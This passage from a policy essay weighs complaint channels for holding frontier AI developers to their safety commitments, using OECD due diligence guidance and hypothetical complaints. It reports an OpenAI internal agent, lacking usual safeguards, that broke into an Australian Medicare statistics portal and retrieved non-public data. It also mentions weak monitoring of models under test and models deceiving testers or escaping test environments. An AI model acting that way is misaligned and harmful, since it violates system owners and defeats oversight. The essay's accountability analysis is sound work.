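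Whoever is right, the dismissals matter to anyone who wants to hold a developer to its promises, because the best evidence is usually inside the company, as it was with Gamma. According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Outsiders could not have learned this from OpenAI's published framework.

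SB 53 would have only partly protected the three researchers. It forbids retaliation against employees who report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company, and lets them sue if it happens. That protection does not cover talking to METR or Redwood Research. The restriction is understandable, because a developer cannot let every employee decide which outsiders may see its secrets. But it leaves a safety researcher who doubts a promise with much less legal protection for approaching the experts best able to judge the evidence than for approaching an office that may never publish an answer.

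The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked it to explain by 13 November what the three had disclosed, to whom, and why this justified dismissal. Such a promise would help, but it would be another voluntary commitment, and an employee would take a considerable risk by relying on it.

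## How a complaint channel for frontier AI commitments could work

Contact points can already take complaints about frontier AI developers, and since February 2026 they have had OECD guidance on due diligence for AI. This route would probably work for a complaint about the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026. It would work less well against a developer that releases a model without a safety report. A review body written into the commitments could deal with missing reports faster, but only if developers agreed to it.

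### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

The OECD released its due diligence guidance for AI at the AI Impact Summit in India, according to the Australian contact point's notice *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (AusNCP, 2026). The guidance is for companies that supply data, computing power or money for AI, companies that build and run AI systems, and companies in any industry that use them. Most of its examples concern the second group, which includes the frontier developers.

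The guidance is voluntary, like the OECD Guidelines, but the OECD says contact points can use it to inform their decisions about alleged violations. A complainant can therefore cite it as evidence of what a careful AI company would have done, although the complaint must still be based on the Guidelines.

The OECD applies its usual six steps of due diligence to AI and gives practical examples for each:

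1. Adopt policies. A company should set thresholds for the risks it will tolerate and make its board responsible for how it handles AI.
2. Look for risks, including misuse the company could reasonably foresee and harm that arises when AI systems interact.
3. Prevent or reduce harm, for instance by restricting what a model can do or suspending it. A company should set a "high bar" for putting a model back into service once it has proved capable of harm.
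4. Track the results, for instance through outside audits of the company's own commitments, and share information about incidents with governments and the people affected.
5. Report publicly, with details of safety tests and "meaningful information" on every significant new release that many people may use.
6. Help to provide remedy for harm the company has caused or contributed to.

The OECD warns that these examples are not a checklist and that some will not suit every company. A contact point could hardly find against a developer just for skipping one, but it could ask what the developer had done instead.

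Under the remedy step, the OECD lists options such as compensation and an apology, and adds that a guarantee against repetition could mean shutting the system down. It also lists ways to obtain remedy, drawing on work by the UN human rights office. The company can act on its own, or people can turn to courts, contact points, independent panels that audit algorithms, or complaint schemes run by companies and industry associations.

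At the start of each step, the OECD also lists related provisions in other AI frameworks. The EU AI Act and the Hiroshima code appear in the lists for policies, risk assessment and public reporting, but not among the seven entries for remedy. The OECD cautions that the lists do not show which frameworks are equivalent, so the omission does not prove that the Act and the code offer no remedy. But the OECD also says that existing frameworks cover remedy "less comprehensively" than its own. That seems right, since a complaint under the AI Act can at most lead to enforcement against a developer, and the Hiroshima reporting framework has no complaint procedure.

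OECD Watch, which spent two years lobbying for a stronger text, was disappointed that the OECD did not list the many harms AI can do to people, workers and the environment, or single out repressive governments as potential misusers of AI. (The OECD does advise companies not to contribute to the use of AI against peaceful protest.) OECD Watch also thinks the OECD should have stated the gaps in other AI laws and standards instead of implying them.

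The OECD left out a full list of harms so that the guidance would stay current as knowledge of the risks changes. This makes sense for companies, but it makes complaints harder to bring, because complainants have to show that their issue falls under the OECD Guidelines. Someone worried about a model that deceives its testers, for example, would have to build that argument from general language about risk. OECD Watch nevertheless recommends citing the guidance in complaints about AI.

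### A hypothetical complaint about the Medicare breach

The breach was real. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

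OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past agent runs, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. In its email, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

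Suppose an Australian health-privacy group complained to the Australian contact point. It might allege that OpenAI let an agent without normal safeguards use the internet with no monitoring that could catch an attack as it happened, then waited at least 29 days to report the breach. It might ask for live monitoring and a deadline for warning anyone whose systems an OpenAI agent breaks into.

Four of the six criteria for an initial assessment should cause little trouble:

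- **Interest.** The Australian contact point accepts that an organisation may have an interest if its mandate relates to what the OECD Guidelines expect of companies, according to AusNCP's *Overview fact sheet* (2026). An individual patient would have a weaker case, because the agent does not seem to have reached patient records.
- **Evidence.** OpenAI's own email admits the main facts.
- **Coverage.** The company must operate in or from Australia. OpenAI sells its products there, and the French contact point considered sales in France enough to accept a complaint about Shein.
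- **Link.** OpenAI's own staff ran the agent, so OpenAI could not blame a customer, as a spyware company might.

The group's point about late reporting has a weakness, however. OpenAI should answer for the weeks before it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, but not for the delay afterwards. It wrote to an address the agency had set up for tip-offs about security flaws. Staff there did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

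The fifth criterion, which concerns the law and parallel proceedings, would be the hardest. The government has sought advice on whether OpenAI committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. If the police investigated, OpenAI's lawyers would probably tell it to say as little as possible in mediation. But Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked at a press conference on 10 November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. If OpenAI had broken no law, the complaint would be more useful, because a court would have nothing to decide.

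The labour-hire complaint failed on this criterion, but a complaint about the mining company PanAust is a more encouraging precedent. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australian National Contact Point AusNCP publishes initial assessment on complaint*, the contact point found the criteria sufficiently met while an official environmental assessment of the company's proposed Frieda River project was still under way. It treated that assessment as a factor in planning mediation, not as a reason to reject the complaint.

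The complaint would probably meet the sixth criterion too, since a decision could help define due diligence for companies whose agents act on their own online. The contact point would have good grounds to accept the complaint, unless a criminal case began first.

OpenAI might object that the contact point was biased, because its secretariat is part of the Treasury and the Australian government is both the victim of the breach and a critic of OpenAI. But an independent examiner on contract would assess the complaint and make the decisions, as in the labour-hire case. The objection would be harder to answer if ministry officials alone ran the contact point.

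### Canberra or Washington

The choice of lead contact point might matter more than any of the criteria. Australia would lead by default because the problem arose there, but OpenAI has its headquarters in the United States and presumably decides there how to monitor its agents. The US contact point, which makes no determinations, could therefore argue that it should lead. Contact points should consider the complainant's preference, according to OECD Watch's *Stage three coordination between NCPs*, so the group should explain from the start why it wants Australia to lead. The group has a better argument than the Rohingya refugees had in Ireland, because the breached system belonged to the Australian government.

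If Australia led, OpenAI could not stop the procedure by refusing mediation. The examiner would still decide whether the company had observed the Guidelines, according to AusNCP's *Complaints process*. If Australia did not lead, it would publish a transfer statement and end its own process.

The contact point allows up to 14 months for the process, so a complaint filed in December 2026 should end around February 2028. That is slow for a request about monitoring, since OpenAI will probably be running very different agents by then. Parliament may also have passed the AI safety law that the government plans to introduce in 2027. The complaint could still produce a public account of what went wrong and a promise to report future breaches sooner. OpenAI would have little to compensate, except perhaps what Services Australia spent on its investigation.

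### A missing safety report with no victim

In another hypothetical case, a developer that signed the Seoul commitments releases its most capable model to the public without a safety report. It calls the release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody has been harmed, but a British AI safety charity complains.

The complaint should not need a victim, as the ING and British Airways cases show. For evidence, the charity would need only dated copies of the release announcement and of the page where the report should have been.

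It is harder to say which rule the developer broke, because a contact point applies the OECD Guidelines, not the Seoul commitments. But the OECD's AI guidance recommends that companies report on how they carry out the voluntary initiatives they have joined. The contact point could not enforce the Seoul promise, but it could ask why the developer had said nothing about keeping it. Calling the release experimental would be a poor defence, because the OECD's recommendation covers any significant release that may be widely used.

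The developer could reply that companies may withhold sensitive information and that disclosure should not impose unreasonable costs. These are good reasons to leave details out of a report, but not to skip the report entirely.

Time would be the main problem. Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro were late by weeks or months, but even contact points that meet their targets should take five months to coordinate and make an initial assessment. The developer could easily publish the report before the contact point decided whether to examine the complaint. The contact point might then drop the complaint, as the British one did when BP withdrew its advertisements.

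So the charity should complain about the developer's practice of publishing reports late instead of about one report. It could document several late reports and ask the developer to promise to publish one with every public release. Such a promise would have a lasting effect even if the missing report appeared in the meantime.

Choosing the lead contact point would be harder than in the Medicare example, because a worldwide release does not clearly cause a problem in any one country. The complaint would probably go to the contact point in the country where the developer has its headquarters. That is usually the United States, whose contact point does not issue determinations. The charity might do better with a complaint against a developer that makes important decisions in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, but the case could still go to the United States because the parent company is American.

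### Three possible designs

There are at least three ways to build a better channel. Contact points could share a panel of AI specialists, the Seoul commitments could include a review body, or an industry association could hear complaints about its members. The OECD mentions contact points, expert audit panels and industry schemes as possible routes to remedy, but does not design one for frontier AI. The designs below, including the deadlines, are original suggestions based on how earlier complaints went.

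| | Contact points with an AI panel | Review body in the commitments | Industry body's own process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Anyone with an interest | Anyone with evidence of a broken promise, including staff | The same, if members agree |
| Text applied | OECD Guidelines, with the 2026 guidance | Seoul commitments and the developer's framework on the relevant date | The body's own code |
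| Confidential evidence | A panel expert sees what the company chooses to show | Signatories agree in advance to open their records to vetted reviewers | Members open their records to hired reviewers, not to each other |
| Protection of staff | National law; an organisation can complain instead | Written permission to talk to the reviewers | A rule against retaliation |
| Deadline | 14 months, often missed | 30 days or six months, depending on the evidence needed | The same, if members agree |
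| Published findings | Only in some countries | Always | Always, if the code requires it |
| If the company refuses | Depends on the country | Finding without it, then removal from the list of signatories | Expulsion |

#### Contact points with an AI panel

A panel of outside specialists would be the easiest design to start, because governments may organise their contact points as they like and Australia already hires outside examiners. Fifty-two separate panels would be wasteful, so the contact points could share one list of specialists. One of these specialists could also independently examine confidential material and report to both sides.

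Finding the specialists may be difficult. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked about the government's plans for AI testing, "Where are those people in the plan?" Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers or hope to, so a panel would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

Staff would also take a risk by complaining directly. The Australian contact point must give the company a copy of the complaint, according to AusNCP's *Submit a complaint*. The 2023 revision addressed the risk of reprisals, according to a presentation by the Luxembourg National Contact Point, but a contact point cannot give an employee their job back. An employee would usually be safer giving information to an organisation that complains in its own name, though this could still breach a duty of confidentiality.

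The panel would give contact points expertise but not more power. The US contact point could still decline to make a determination, and a company could still refuse to show its records. Governments could discourage refusal by taking it into account when they buy AI services. This might work better than withholding trade support, which large American developers may not need.

#### A review body in the commitments

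A review body could settle questions that the Seoul commitments leave to each company. It could decide what "deployment" means, or whether OpenAI's safeguards for High cyber risk applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, and publish its interpretation for everyone to use in future. The body should apply the version of a developer's framework that was in force when the developer acted, so that the developer can't avoid a complaint by rewriting the framework afterwards.

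The main advantage would be access to evidence, because signatories would agree in advance to open the relevant records to vetted reviewers. If a company then refused, the body could find that the company "has not demonstrated" that it kept its promise, as the Canadian contact point did with China Gold. A company like Gamma would then have less to gain by withholding its records.

Signatories should also give staff written permission to talk to named reviewers through a secure channel. This would be more useful than a general promise not to punish people who raise concerns, because an employee could show the permission to a court. Clear written terms might have prevented the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, or at least made it easier to resolve.

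Governments should appoint the reviewers, and signatories should pay a fixed fee that they cannot withdraw after a finding against them. Even a thorough investigation, such as METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, may look less independent when the company being investigated chose the reviewer.

The obvious weakness is that the body would depend on companies' consent. It could not consider a complaint about a developer that had never signed the commitments, and a signatory could withdraw. An OECD National Contact Point might still be able to act in both cases.

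#### An industry body's own process

An industry association could probably start soonest, since it would need no agreement between governments. It could also use its members' technical knowledge. But when members control the process, they can have conflicts of interest. Bonsucro's board, for example, included customers of the company complained about.

If AI developers judged complaints against each other, they might be lenient in the hope of the same treatment later, or harsh to damage a competitor. Seeing each other's confidential records could also raise problems under competition law. The OECD advises companies in joint initiatives to consult competition authorities and to be open about what they are doing. The association should therefore have outside reviewers decide complaints and publish their findings without needing the members' approval.

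Expulsion would matter only if membership was worth having, for instance because customers or insurers asked for it. A contact point might be able to hear complaints about the association itself, as the British contact point did with Bonsucro, but that would add months or years to the process.

The review body looks like the best place to complain about a broken promise, because it would judge the developer against the promise itself and could see the evidence. Someone harmed by an AI system would be better off going to a contact point, because the developer's duty to help repair the harm does not depend on what it signed.

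### 883 days and the next model

Complaints that contact points closed in 2025 took an average of 883 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol about five months later. If a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had been filed on the day of its release and took the average time, it would close in July 2028. That is almost six times as long as the gap between the two releases.

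A finding that late could still be useful if it concerned an ongoing practice, such as publishing safety reports late or interpreting a threshold too narrowly, but it would be nearly useless as a warning about the model itself. Meeting the OECD's 14-month target would help, but not enough to solve this problem.

Two deadlines would make more sense than one. Reviewers can often decide from public documents whether a company published a safety report on time, so 30 days should be enough. They would need longer to decide whether its safeguards were adequate, since they would have to read internal records and hear from staff. Six months seems realistic, given that the British contact point took nine months to handle the complaint against Vedanta with a small staff and little help from the company. If a new model with the same problem came out in the meantime, the reviewers could add it to the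 existing complaint instead of starting again.

### Objections

Security is the most serious practical concern. A finding that explained how a model escaped its test environment could help someone else repeat the attack. But reviewers can publish their conclusions and keep the technical details private. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government withheld its full review, apparently for national security reasons, but published all 18 recommendations. OpenAI's email explained the breach in a few sentences without giving instructions for repeating it. Some findings would be harder to explain without the evidence. The public would then have to trust the reviewers, which is another reason companies should not choose them.

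A public complaint channel would also attract weak complaints, many of them written with AI. This matters because genuine warnings can already go unseen, as one from OpenAI did for a day and a half in a public inbox in the Medicare breach. It would help to require a short form in which complainants quote the promise, say what the company did and attach dated evidence. Reviewers could reject any complaint that lacked one of these, and answer a hundred complaints about the same release with one decision. A fee would also reduce the number of complaints, but it would keep out people with good evidence and little money.

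Companies would probably respond, to some extent, by promising less, because a lawyer who knows that outsiders will judge a framework will want vaguer wording. The reviewers could discourage this by saying publicly when a promise was too vague to assess. Governments could also make participation a condition for contracts, as Canada did for trade support. Coker reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for strong global standards on AI safeguards at the UN Security Council in September 2026, so OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse. Still, some companies would leave or never sign. Losing a few might be worth it if the remaining promises meant more, but not if those companies were building the most dangerous models.

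Another objection is that the law already enforces these commitments, or soon will. California can penalise a developer for not following its own framework, and the EU has its own rules. Australia plans a regulator that could punish companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly", but its rules do not exist yet. The recommendations the government accepted ask officials to consider reporting deadlines, without setting any rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Where a regulator can compel evidence and impose penalties, people should normally go there first. But regulators can ignore a complaint without explaining why, as may have happened with the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. A complaint channel would be worth having mainly for promises that no law covers and for complainants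 who would otherwise get no answer, so it should have less to do if governments legislate well.

The hardest objection to a complaint channel is that frontier AI could do irreparable harm. A complaint procedure is no use after a catastrophe, and its recommendations would not stop a developer determined to release a dangerous model. Telenor completed the sale of its Myanmar business while a complaint about the sale was pending, and a careless developer could likewise release a model before a complaint was resolved. Only a law that lets someone block a release could reliably prevent that.

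Before a catastrophe, however, there may be smaller failures that people can complain about, such as a skipped test, a late report or an agent that breaks into a statistics portal. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, but added that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. Complaints about such failures would help only if reviewers finished before the developer released a much more capable model, and passed urgent evidence to a regulator the day they received it.
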